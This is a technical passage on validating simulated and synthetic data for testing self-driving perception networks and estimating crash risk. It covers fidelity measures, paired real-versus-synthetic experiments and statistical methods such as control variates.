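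*Transferability* is the degree to which a test result on synthetic data also holds on equivalent real data. A paired test like this one measures it directly. *Fidelity* is how closely synthetic data match reality in a stated respect. A source can have high fidelity in one respect and low in another, so a tester has to choose which respect matters.

### Five things to compare

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four kinds of fidelity for a single image. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fifth, which concerns the parts of the image that determined the network's output. The table shows how a twin can pass each test but fail the next.

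| What the tester compares | How a twin can pass this test and fail the next |
|---|---|
| Appearance of the two images | Differences too small for a person to notice change the network's internal activations |
| Activations inside the network | Thousands of activations match, but the few that decide whether a child is present do not |
| Outputs | The network reports the same 19 of 20 objects in both images, but finds the twentieth, a nearby child, only in the twin |
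| Safety-relevant errors | The network finds the child in both images, but in the twin it relies on an unnaturally sharp edge around the coat |
| Evidence behind the output | The evidence matches in every image, but the real car brakes later than the simulated one |

Each of the first three tests has the same form. For outputs, if F is the network, x_r the real image and x_s its twin, the tester requires

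D(F(x_r), F(x_s)) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between two outputs and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a synthetic twin that looks like a real image is guaranteed to produce a similar output under two conditions. The network must be *locally robust*, meaning that its output barely changes for any image within some distance of the twin, and the real image must lie within that distance. Neural networks are often not robust enough, so a photorealistic twin can produce a different output from the real photograph.

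A twin can also fail an early test and pass a later one. For example, a generator may draw the wrong outline for a pedestrian 200 metres away, and the detector may then miss the pedestrian in the twin but not in reality. This error makes no difference to safety if the car is moving slowly.

A weakness of the formal definitions is that a synthetic image need only match at least one real image of the same scenario. Suppose a detector finds a child in 99 of 100 real photographs of a scenario. A generator that always drew an easily detected child would satisfy the definitions every time and never reproduce the miss. A paired test avoids this because every photograph, including the one with the miss, has its own synthetic counterpart.

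### Image-quality scores

Developers of image generators usually report how closely their pictures resemble real ones. The simplest score is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared difference between matching pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared difference)

in decibels, and higher is better. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA and then uses Gaussian splatting to make the images look more like the recording. Over 3,144 viewpoints, the PSNR rose from 11.2 to 16.7 decibels. The typical error in a pixel therefore fell from roughly 27% of the brightness range to 15%.

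A score averaged over the whole image barely changes if the generator leaves out a child. In the earlier camera example, a child 12 metres away was 100 pixels high. If the child is 35 pixels wide, that is 0.17% of a 1920 × 1080 image. If leaving the child out made each of those pixels wrong by half the brightness range, a PSNR of 16.7 decibels would fall by less than 0.1 decibels.

Two other common scores use networks trained on ordinary photographs. *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS) compares a network's responses to matching patches of two images. *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares two collections of images. As *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) explains, FID fits one normal distribution to the network's responses to real images and another to its responses to synthetic ones, then measures the distance between the two distributions.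 Lower is better for both.

FID does not depend on which twin belongs to which real scene, so shuffling the twins would leave the score unchanged but remove any agreement between individual misses. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) similarly objects that collection-level scores like FID cannot evaluate images for a specific perception algorithm.

Results conflict on whether these scores predict a driving system's behaviour. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) tested perception networks on scenes redrawn by neural rendering. Of the four image scores it considered, LPIPS and FID correlated most strongly with the drop in the networks' performance. In one test, the researchers moved the virtual camera sideways from the recorded path. At 0, 1 and 2 metres, FID worsened from 52 to 77 to 96, and the accuracy of a network that maps the road from camera images fell from 59 to 52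 to 40 points. The unfamiliar view may itself have caused part of that fall. On streets in areas absent from the network's training data, the same change in FID accompanied a smaller loss, from 26 to 19 points.

*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Lambertenghi and Stocco, examined 13 image quality metrics and two methods of making simulated images look real. The metrics were not consistent across driving tasks. In 2025, Safaei and colleagues took pairs of real and simulated images and compared how similar the images were with how similar a network's outputs were for them. The rank correlations for three networks were weak, at −0.02, 0.21 and −0.10.

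The results may conflict because image quality varied more in one test than in the other. The neural-rendering test included badly degraded images, which can be detected with a score, whereas images from a single simulator probably vary much less in quality. If so, testers can use image scores to discard broken images, but not to decide whether the rest are good enough for a safety test.

### Real streets regenerated from their labels

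Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, carried out a paired test of a whole synthetic source. The system under test was a *semantic segmentation* network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Their first step worked as follows:

1. They took 500 photographs from Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes. Each comes with a label map that gives the correct class of every pixel.
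2. A generative network called vid2vid, which had learned from Cityscapes, turned each label map back into a picture. The photograph and its twin therefore had exactly the same label map.
3. They ran the segmentation network, unchanged, on both.
4. They compared its scores on each photograph with its scores on the twin.

The score was *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels that the network and the label both assign to a class divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the label marks 3,000 pixels as a person and the network marks 2,800, with 2,400 overlapping, the IoU is 2,400 / 3,400, or 0.71.

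The correlation between real and synthetic scores was about 0.7 for both cars and people, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. At that level, the synthetic scores account for about half of the variation in the real ones (0.7² = 0.49). The correlation was only 0.40 for scores averaged over all classes in each image.

Correlation does not measure a constant difference between real and synthetic scores. If the network scored 0.2 lower on every twin, the correlation would be 1, but an assessor who used the synthetic scores would underestimate the network's performance. A high correlation may also come simply from object size. Small, distant cars are hard to segment in both a photograph and its twin, and a tester could identify those scenes from the label map without generating a twin. Comparing only scenes with cars of similar size would show how much the generator adds.

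The researchers repeated the test with 15,000 video frames, and the correlation for the all-class average rose to 0.46. These frames had no human labels, so other networks produced the label maps, which may have made the agreement look better than it was. If the labelling network and the network under test both missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian would be absent from both the label map and the twin. The tested network's output would then count as correct on both images.

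#### Telling the two sets of results apart

A network can make different mistakes on two images and still score the same on both, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also examined which classes the network confused. On the larger set, the mistakes were fairly similar for classes that cover large areas, such as road, building and sky, and less similar for other classes.

The researchers then trained a *discriminator*, software that classifies an input as real or synthetic using only the network's results. For each region the network had marked, the discriminator received 35 measurements, such as the region's size and the network's uncertainty along its boundary. Using simple rules learned from these measurements, it easily separated results on real images from results on synthetic ones. It did even better on average when given only regions that the network had got completely wrong. The network's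 failures on synthetic images were therefore recognisably different from its failures on real images, despite the correlation of 0.7.

The source can still be useful. On the smaller set, most of the rules used measurements taken at region boundaries, which vid2vid seems to have trouble drawing. A slightly blurred edge around a building may have no effect on driving, and the researchers say practical testing may not require closing the gap completely. But the discriminator's accuracy did not follow the difference in IoU from class to class, so a tester could not have found these differences from the scores.

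#### From real labels to simulated ones

Regenerating photographed scenes adds no new situations, so in the second step a simulator supplies the label maps. A tester arranges a scene in CARLA, such as a child running into the street, and keeps only the map of which pixels are road, car and child. The same generator then turns this map into a picture. If the first step showed that results on the generator's pictures transfer to real ones, the tester hopes the same holds for the new scene.

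That step assumes that simulated label maps are much closer to real ones than simulated pictures are to photographs. This is plausible because a label map contains no texture, reflections or camera noise, which are hard to simulate. But its shapes and positions may still be unrealistic. CARLA's pedestrians may have less varied outlines than real ones, and its cars may park too neatly. These differences could matter because the generator has learned only from maps of real streets.

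Rosenzweig and colleagues tried the second step on 100 random CARLA scenes of about 140 images each. The network's average IoU was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the regenerated Cityscapes photographs, and its mistakes were distributed differently. The new scenes may have been harder, or the generator may have rendered them less well. One image contained an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign. CARLA also lacked some classes, which makes the averages harder to compare. The CARLA scenes had no real counterparts, so the experiment could not test the assumption.

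For a direct test, the tester would rebuild a real street in CARLA, export the label map and generate a picture from it. The tester would then compare the network's results on that picture and on the original photograph of the street. This comparison would include the effect of any errors in the simulated labels, which the first step leaves out.

The method also loses whatever the label map does not record. The CARLA scenes had random weather and lighting, but the label map records only classes, which are the same at noon and at dusk, so those settings never reached the generator. If a detector misses a child because of a dark coat in poor light, neither step can be relied on to reproduce the miss.

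### When the twins have different labels

Rosenzweig and colleagues used one label map for both images in a pair. Most simulators create their own labels, which can cause differences in scores that are unrelated to the network.

In 2024, researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, encountered this problem when testing YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, by Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, compares two versions of the detector on five drives from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and on their simulated copies in Virtual KITTI 2. On one drive through a crowded urban area, the larger version's average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) was 0.75 on the real images and 0.63 on the simulated ones.

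But people had labelled 2,898 vehicles in the real images, while the simulator had labelled 5,327 in the simulated copies, including cars almost completely hidden behind others. The detector's "false positives" in the real images were often real cars that nobody had labelled, and many of its "misses" in the simulated images were cars that even a person could hardly see. On another drive, the real and simulated images had the same number of labelled vehicles, but the simulated copy left out some of the real cars. A tester can avoid part of this problem by comparing the detector's outputs on the two images directly, but only if both images contain the same objects.

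For a second experiment, the TNO researchers reconstructed an intersection in Eindhoven and placed vehicles at random on its lanes. They labelled 60 real frames for each of four conditions and generated 1,000 simulated ones. The larger detector scored as follows:

| Conditions | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

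The simulation agreed with the real videos on rainy nights, but the other rows show that this was a coincidence. In the simulation, darkness alone caused the drop in performance, and rain made no difference. In the real videos, darkness alone had little effect, but performance fell sharply in the rain at night. A tester who checked only rainy nights would wrongly conclude that the simulation was accurate, and a developer who relied on it would work on the wrong problem. However, each real condition came from a single 15-minute video, so something else about the rainy night may have contributed to the drop.

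The researchers also used statistical tests to compare average scores. On one KITTI drive, the larger detector averaged 0.50 on both the original frames and their twins. A test that treated the two sets of frames as unrelated found no difference, while a paired test, which subtracts each twin's score from its original's, found a small but consistent one. But a paired test of averages could not distinguish the two cases at the start of this section, because the average difference is zero in both, so the tester has to count the failures that coincide.

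Fokkinga and colleagues wanted to validate a simulation without a large set of labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence varied with a vehicle's position in real and simulated images, which requires no labels, and found that the patterns usually differed. The comparison can reveal a problem but cannot show that test results transfer to the real world. They conclude that nobody has yet found a method that works without real data.

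### Counting only the errors that affect safety

*Safety-aware fidelity* requires the network to make the same safety-relevant errors on both images. Let S(x) be the list of safety-relevant objects that the network reports in image x. The twin passes if

S(x_r) = S(x_s)

Suppose a scene contains one car just ahead and another far away. If the network misses both cars in the photograph but only the distant one in the synthetic twin, the twin fails the test, because testing on it alone would miss a dangerous error. If the network misses the nearby car in both images, the twin passes, because testing on it would reveal the network's serious mistake.

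Cheng and colleagues tried this on 90 KITTI photographs. They made three synthetic versions of each, one in the style of CARLA and two with a diffusion model that followed either the outlines or the depths in the photograph. They ran three standard object detectors on the images and counted disagreements, meaning large objects that a detector found in the photograph or its synthetic version but not in both. They also tried five values each for the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. The table gives the number of disagreements at the best settings, so lower is better.

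| Detector | CARLA style | Guided by outlines | Guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

A source's fidelity depends on the detector as well as the images. For FCOS, the CARLA-style pictures produced half as many disagreements as those guided by outlines, but for SSD300 the two were almost equal. In six of the nine combinations, the settings that best reproduced safety-relevant errors differed from those that best reproduced all outputs. The choice of settings had a modest effect, with the best producing 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst.

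The researchers chose the best of 125 settings using the same 90 photographs on which they reported results, so the improvement might be smaller on new photographs. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such settings work for scenes with no real counterpart, which testers most want to simulate. All three sources started from real photographs, which kept the objects in place. When the researchers used the image generator DALL-E 3 to create scenes from written descriptions, they could not control the number and position of the vehicles well enough to compare individual objects.

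Safety-relevant objects are harder to define than the formula suggests. Cheng and colleagues ignored any object whose size in the image fell below a threshold, which they call an oversimplification. The child 12 metres away covers about 3,500 pixels, while the 2-metre by 2-metre back of a van 30 metres away covers about 4,400, so a threshold of 4,000 pixels would keep the van and discard the child. Their total also weights both kinds of disagreement equally, although an object missed only in the real image leads to false confidence and one missed only in the twin leads to a false alarm.

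### Checking the evidence behind an output

*Decisive-feature fidelity* (DFF) is a measure of whether the network relied on the same parts of the two images. To find those parts, software searches for the smallest change to an image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. Pixels that had to change a lot count as strong evidence. The software averages the changes within each cell of a 16 × 16 grid to produce an evidence map M, and compares the two maps:

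DFF = (1/n) · Σ [M_p(x_r) − M_p(x_s)]²

Here M_p is the evidence in cell p, and n = 256 is the number of cells. A DFF of zero means the maps are identical, so despite the name, a lower DFF means higher fidelity.

Suppose a grid has four cells, containing the left edge of the road, the right edge, the sky and a building. The real map is (0.04, 0.04, 0, 0) and the synthetic one is (0.04, 0, 0.04, 0). The network may steer at the same angle in both, but in the synthetic twin it uses the sky instead of the right edge of the road. DFF is (0 + 0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0) / 4, or 0.0008. The search uses the network's internals, so it is not black-box testing.

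Safaei and colleagues (2025) applied DFF to 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. For one pair, they adjusted a generator so that a network would mark the same drivable area in both images. The difference in output fell by 74%, but the difference in evidence rose by 16%. They then adjusted the generator to match the evidence too. For all three networks they tested, this reduced the average DFF on held-out pairs.

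#### Ten generators and three networks

In a follow-up benchmark, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten versions of a diffusion model to redraw KITTI scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI. One learned only to reproduce the target pictures. The training of the other nine also rewarded similar outputs or similar evidence. They then ran three fixed networks, which predicted steering angle, drivable area and lane lines, on 96 real images and the ten synthetic versions of each.

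If similar outputs meant similar evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a strong negative correlation. The rank correlations were weak:

| Network | 96 main pairs | 95% interval | 60 pairs from other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.02 |

For steering, pairs with more similar outputs had slightly less similar evidence. Image similarity and the similarity of internal activations were also poor guides to how similar the evidence was, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.22 on the main pairs. Of the 2,880 combinations of image, generator and network, 426 (14.8%) looked good by the ordinary measures but had a large difference in evidence. The expected share would be 13.5% if the ordinary measures were unrelated to the difference in evidence.

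How the pictures looked was also a poor guide to output. One of the three generators that produced visibly broken pictures had the best agreement on drivable area, 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the generator whose pictures were closest to their targets.

Noise in the evidence maps could also produce weak correlations. To check that the measure works, the researchers trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness indicated the correct angle, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. Both copies agreed equally well with the original network's outputs, but the difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. DFF therefore detected a reliance on the patch that the outputs did not reveal. The map was still blurred, however. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received only about 17% of the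 evidence, 3.5 times its share by area, although the network depended on it almost entirely.

The researchers also recalculated the evidence with a second, simpler method. The two methods ranked the pairs similarly for drivable area (correlation 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For those two networks, it is therefore unclear how much of the weak relationship between image similarity and evidence is due to measurement error. The drivable-area result is more convincing, although image similarity did correlate moderately with evidence for that network on the 60 pairs from other drives (−0.41, in the expected direction).

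The comparison with appearance is also limited because the image scores measured similarity to the Virtual KITTI picture that the generator was trying to reproduce, while DFF compared the generated picture with the real photograph. The benchmark therefore does not show whether generated pictures that look more like the photograph also match it more closely in the evidence that DFF compares.

Rewarding similar evidence during training had no detectable benefit. None of the nine generators trained this way had a significantly lower DFF than the ordinary one, although a 2025 study had reported an improvement. The earlier study adjusted a few settings, whereas this one retrained the whole generator and selected pairs more strictly, so the researchers cannot say which change explains the different result. With only 96 pairs, they also cannot rule out a small benefit.

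All the images came from one dataset and one camera, and the 96 main pairs came from only three drives. The tests were open-loop and included no lidar, pedestrian detector or braking decision. Safaei and colleagues propose treating a large difference in evidence as a reason to investigate or reject a synthetic result, but a small difference does not show that the result is safe to use. The check takes about one second per image for each network, so a developer could use it to decide which scenes to examine by hand.

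### A procedure for testing a source

A tester who wants to use synthetic scenes of children stepping out between parked cars could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the use.** The tester names the exact version of the detector, the failure, the conditions and the required result before running anything. For example, the twins must reproduce at least 80% of missed pedestrians within 30 metres, on dry residential streets at dusk. This permits no conclusion yet, but it prevents the tester from choosing a convenient standard afterwards.

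2. **Collect real scenes and build their twins.** The scenes must include failures, and actors or dummies can stage the dangerous ones on a track. The tester sets some streets aside for step 6. Splitting the data by street matters because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

3. **Check the twins.** The tester confirms that each person has the right size and position, applies the same labelling rule to both images, and uses image scores to discard broken pictures. Twins that pass are fit for a paired test, but not yet for a safety test.

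4. **Compare real scenes with each other.** The tester records some scenes twice. If the detector misses different people on the two recordings, even an excellent twin cannot be expected to agree with the original every time. In 2025 Safaei and colleagues suggested setting acceptance limits from matched real pairs in this way. The result tells the tester whether the standard in step 1 is achievable.

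5. **Run the detector on both and count the coinciding failures.** The tester fills in the four counts from the first table separately for each condition. The precision depends on the number of real failures. If the twins reproduce 9 of 10, the 95% interval runs from 56% to almost 100%, and if they reproduce 90 of 100, it runs from 82% to 95%. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would need about 100,000 real encounters to produce 100 failures, unless the tester deliberately chose difficult ones. A good result permits developers to use the source to look for this kind of failure in these conditions. Where the outputs agree, the tester can also compare the evidence. A large difference calls for inspection, and a small one removes only one reason for doubt.

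6. **Repeat the test on the streets set aside.** The tester does this after all adjustments to the generator are finished. If the result holds, the tester can use the source for new scenes of the same kind, but not for snow, freeways or anything else missing from the pairs.

7. **Generate new scenes and stage a sample of them on a track.** The sample should include scenes the detector passed as well as those it failed, because checking only the failures would never reveal false confidence. Agreement supports the use of the remaining synthetic results within the range that the sample covers. How to turn those results into a failure rate for the road is a separate problem.

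8. **Test again after every update to the detector or the generator.** A new detector may rely on different parts of the image, so twins that reproduced the old version's misses may not reproduce the new one's. The tester can reuse the recordings and labels, but has to run the new version on both images in each pair and count the failures again.

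## Combining road and simulated results in one risk estimate

A team estimating how often its car will fail may have results from a few hundred scenarios driven on real roads and tens of thousands run in a simulator. There are too few road results to estimate the real failure rate precisely. The simulator produces enough results for a precise estimate, but of the failure rate of a simulated car in simulated traffic. If the team pooled the two sets, the simulator's errors would dominate the total, so the team first has to find out how far the two rates differ and why.

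### Where the difference comes from

Let θ_r be the car's true failure rate on the road and θ_s its true failure rate in the simulator, which the team would see after unlimited runs. The team knows only the estimates from its tests, θ̂_r and θ̂_s. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the estimates into three errors:

θ̂_s − θ̂_r = (θ̂_s − θ_s) + (θ_s − θ_r) + (θ_r − θ̂_r)

The first bracket is the simulation's sampling error, which shrinks as the team runs more simulations. The last bracket is the road sampling error, which shrinks only with more road tests. The middle bracket is the simulator's bias. More data of either kind can help the team measure the bias, but only a better simulator reduces it.

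In their example, a failure is a near miss, and the car has 17 in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The standard error is 0.81 percentage points for the road estimate and 0.33 for the simulated one, and therefore 0.88 for the difference between them. Even unlimited simulation would reduce the last figure only to 0.81, because most of the uncertainty comes from the road tests.

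### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues define *Risk Estimation Fidelity* (REF) as a requirement on the two estimates. A simulator meets it if

Pr(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the largest difference the team will tolerate and 1 − α is the confidence it wants. They choose 2 percentage points and 95%.

The observed difference is −1.15 points. The calculation treats the difference as normally distributed around this value with a standard error of 0.88:

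Φ((2 + 1.15) / 0.88) − Φ((−2 + 1.15) / 0.88) ≈ 0.83

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the true difference were 1.15 points and the team repeated both tests many times, the estimates would be within 2 points of each other 83% of the time, so the simulator fails the check.

The team then doubles the number of simulated scenarios to 4,000, which contain 102 near misses, and the probability rises to 0.91. Most of this increase comes from the simulated rate rising from 2.25% to 2.55%, rather than from the larger sample itself. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have risen only to 0.84. Next the team improves the simulator, and 2,000 new runs contain 58 near misses (2.9%). The probability is now just over 0.95, and the simulator passes.

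A tolerance of 2 percentage points is generous when the road rate is 3.4%. With large enough samples, a simulator that gave a rate of 1.5% would pass despite underestimating the risk by more than half. Zhao and colleagues point out that relative error often matters more than absolute error, and that overlooking a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. A practical version might therefore set a tighter limit on underestimates.

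Passing the check also doesn't improve the team's estimate of the near-miss rate on the road. In the last part of the example, the improved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and produces 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval doesn't account for the simulator's bias. Widening it by the 2-point tolerance on each side gives 0.7% to 5.0%, which is wider than the 1.8% to 5.0% from the 500 road scenarios alone.

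### When neither sample contains a failure

If the team counts crashes instead of near misses, both samples will probably contain none. Both estimates are then zero, and so are their standard errors, because the usual variance formula, θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n, is zero when θ̂ is. The calculated probability of agreement is therefore 1, and the simulator passes however small ε is.

Suppose the car crashes in one in 10,000 road scenarios but only one in a million simulated ones. The simulator then understates the risk a hundredfold. Yet a test of 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones has about a 95% chance of producing no crashes, in which case the simulator passes.

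An exact calculation avoids the false certainty, but there is still too little data. By the rule for failure-free miles, 500 scenarios without a crash show only that the road crash rate is probably below 0.6%. To confirm that the two crash rates agree to within one in a million, the team would need about three million road scenarios without a crash, which would be enough to establish the road rate without the simulator.

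Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check may approve a simulator in this way and that a failed check is more informative than a passed one. They propose combining the statistics with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully engineers developed it, but leave the mathematics to future work.

### Correcting the simulator with paired scenarios

REF compares separate samples of road and simulated scenarios. If the 500 road scenarios happen to include unusually many difficult ones, the road estimate will be too high, and a separate set of simulations will not reveal the error. Running the same 500 scenarios in the simulator can reveal it, because the simulated car will probably have more near misses than usual.

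To extend the example, suppose the team reruns its 500 road scenarios in the improved simulator and gets 14 near misses. Eleven of them occur in scenarios that also had a near miss on the road, so the simulator misses six of the 17 real ones and adds three of its own. Let Y be 1 if a scenario has a near miss on the road and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the simulator. The simplest paired estimate starts from the rate in the N = 50,000 extra simulations and adds the average error found in the n = 500 pairs:

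θ̂ = S̄_N + (Ȳ_n − S̄_n) = 2.83% + (3.4% − 2.8%) = 3.43%

If the extra simulated scenarios and the paired ones come from the same distribution, the average of this estimate over many repetitions is E[S] + E[Y] − E[S] = E[Y], the true road rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*.

The method of *control variates* adds a weight, β, to the simulated results:

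θ̂ = Ȳ_n − β(S̄_n − S̄_N)

With β = 1 this is the estimate above, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. If simulation is unlimited, S̄_N has no sampling error, and the variance is

Var(θ̂) = [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, S) + β² Var(S)] / n

This is smallest when β = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S). Substituting that value gives

Var(θ̂) = [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, S)² / Var(S)] / n = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between road and simulated results across scenarios. The number of road tests needed for a given precision falls by the same factor:

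| Correlation | Road tests still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

When the number of extra simulations is limited, ρ² is multiplied by N/(N + n), where N is the number of extra simulations and n is the number of paired road and simulated tests. A team with a correlation of 0.95 but only four extra simulations per pair would still need 28% of the road tests it would need without simulation.

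In the example, the correlation is 0.70 and the standard error falls from 0.81 to 0.58 points. The 500 paired scenarios therefore give about the same precision as 980 road scenarios without a simulator. The choice of weight matters more when the correlation is low. If road and simulated results vary equally, a full weight of β = 1 makes the estimate less precise than road tests alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

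### Measured savings

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, applied control variates to real driving in *Sim2Val*. They replayed 138 recorded drives through intersections in a simulator that reconstructs each scene from the recording, and ran 781 extra simulations. Control variates reduced the variance of their estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Road tests alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision. The reduction was close to the maximum of 85%, which 781 extra simulations for 138 pairs would give if real and simulated results were perfectly correlated.

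In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations. They used prediction-powered inference with confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. The table compares results from the two papers.

| Test | Correlation | Saving |
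|---|---|---|
| Road driving, closest distance at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | above 0.9 | 83% fewer road drives |
| Closed-loop position error near long vehicles, paired with open-loop results (Luo and colleagues) | 0.79 | 51% fewer closed-loop runs |
| Robot arm, first control policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.72 | over 25% fewer physical trials |
| Robot arm, second control policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.59 | over 20% fewer physical trials |
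| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 0.07 | under 1% |
| Robot arm, second policy with easier starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | −0.05 | none |

The savings increase with the correlation, as the formula predicts, but the robot arm's savings are smaller than predicted. At a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of nearly half. Part of the shortfall probably comes from using intervals that hold for small samples, and part comes from giving the simulator full weight instead of the best weight.

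The road-driving result may be hard to repeat with new software. The same driving policy produced the recordings and the simulated drives, and the simulator started from the recordings. If the simulated car stayed close to its recorded path, its closest distance to other vehicles would necessarily have been almost the same as in the recording. A new version that drives differently would leave that path more often, and the correlation would probably fall.

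When correlation is low, a team can train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and other facts about the scenario. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained one on 50 of their 200 pairs. They write that getting the same precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. The variances they report imply that the whole procedure improved precision only as much as about 6% more real tests would.

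*X4Val* (2026), a later project, also uses learned predictions, with inputs that include the car's speed and acceleration and features of the front-camera image. One of its case studies estimates a planner's open-loop error in Germany, which it treats as a new market with little local testing. For robot arms, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) pairs physical trials with scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting.

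The formula assumes that the correlation and the best weight are known, but the team has to estimate both from its few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a popular method that estimates the weight from the data does better than real results alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of real results.

A narrower confidence interval also doesn't help if it misses the true value too often. Badithela and colleagues checked how often this happens by treating one simulator setting as reality, so that they could calculate the true average from many runs. The control-variate intervals appeared to become less reliable as the researchers added simulations. Their own intervals have a mathematical guarantee, but only if the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution. In the robot-arm experiments, the physical objects were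 mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from a separate collection of 3D models, so the guarantee holds only approximately. A driving team would face the same problem if its road tests came from one city and its extra simulations from a library of difficult scenarios.

### Failures the road tests never contain

All these savings apply to averages of things that happen on every drive or in every trial, such as the distance to the nearest car. Crashes are rarer, and if none of the paired road scenarios contains one, Y is always zero and so is its estimated covariance with the simulated results. The best estimated weight is then β = 0, which discards the simulated results. If the team sets β = 1 instead and the simulator also produces no crashes in the pairs, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's uncorrected crash rate.

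Without a further assumption, no statistical method can use simulated results to bring the upper limit on the crash rate much below the limit from road tests alone. After 10,000 road scenarios without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit is about three crashes in 10,000 scenarios. The car might have a fault that causes crashes almost that often but never appears in the simulator. The paired road and simulated results could look the same with or without this fault, even after a billion simulations.

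A few road crashes would not help much, because high correlations are hard to achieve for rare events, even with a good simulator. Suppose the car crashes in one road scenario in a million, and a simulator reproduces 90% of those crashes and raises a false alarm in only one scenario in 10,000. There are then about 100 false alarms for every real crash, so the correlation between simulated and road results is only 0.09, and the simulator reduces the number of road tests needed by less than 1%.

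Estimating a rare event's rate within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 400 occurrences, as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) calculates for power failures. Even a correlation of 0.95, which would reduce the driving needed by about 90%, would leave enough driving for about 40 real crashes.

Related methods have shown the same weakness elsewhere. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine-learning predictions to choose which cases to label, reports intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and is only one part of validation. They leave extreme risks to later work. However, a team can use the paired method to estimate how often near misses occur and extrapolate from that to crashes.

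### The circularity objection

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, the part of the software that makes driving decisions. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. If they are right, simulation replaces one validation problem with another that is just as hard, so the team has to answer this more basic objection before extrapolating.

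Their argument has four steps:

1. A team shows that its simulator predicts the accident rate of driving policy π to within one in a billion.
2. It replaces π with a new policy, π′.
3. With a probability of one in 100 million, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident.
4. The simulator contains no model of that confusion, because π never caused it. It therefore misses an accident risk ten times as large as its permitted error, although it was accurate for π.

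This proves that a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software is not guaranteed to be accurate for the next. It doesn't prove that checking a simulator always takes as much evidence as checking a car, because the argument applies only to a team that has tested a single output of its simulator, the overall accident rate. A team can test much more than that.

Every drive provides evidence about braking, steering, camera noise and computing delays, so engineers can compare these parts of the simulator with reality thousands of times without waiting for a crash. The results also remain valid when the driving software changes, because tyres grip the road the same way whichever software applies the brakes.

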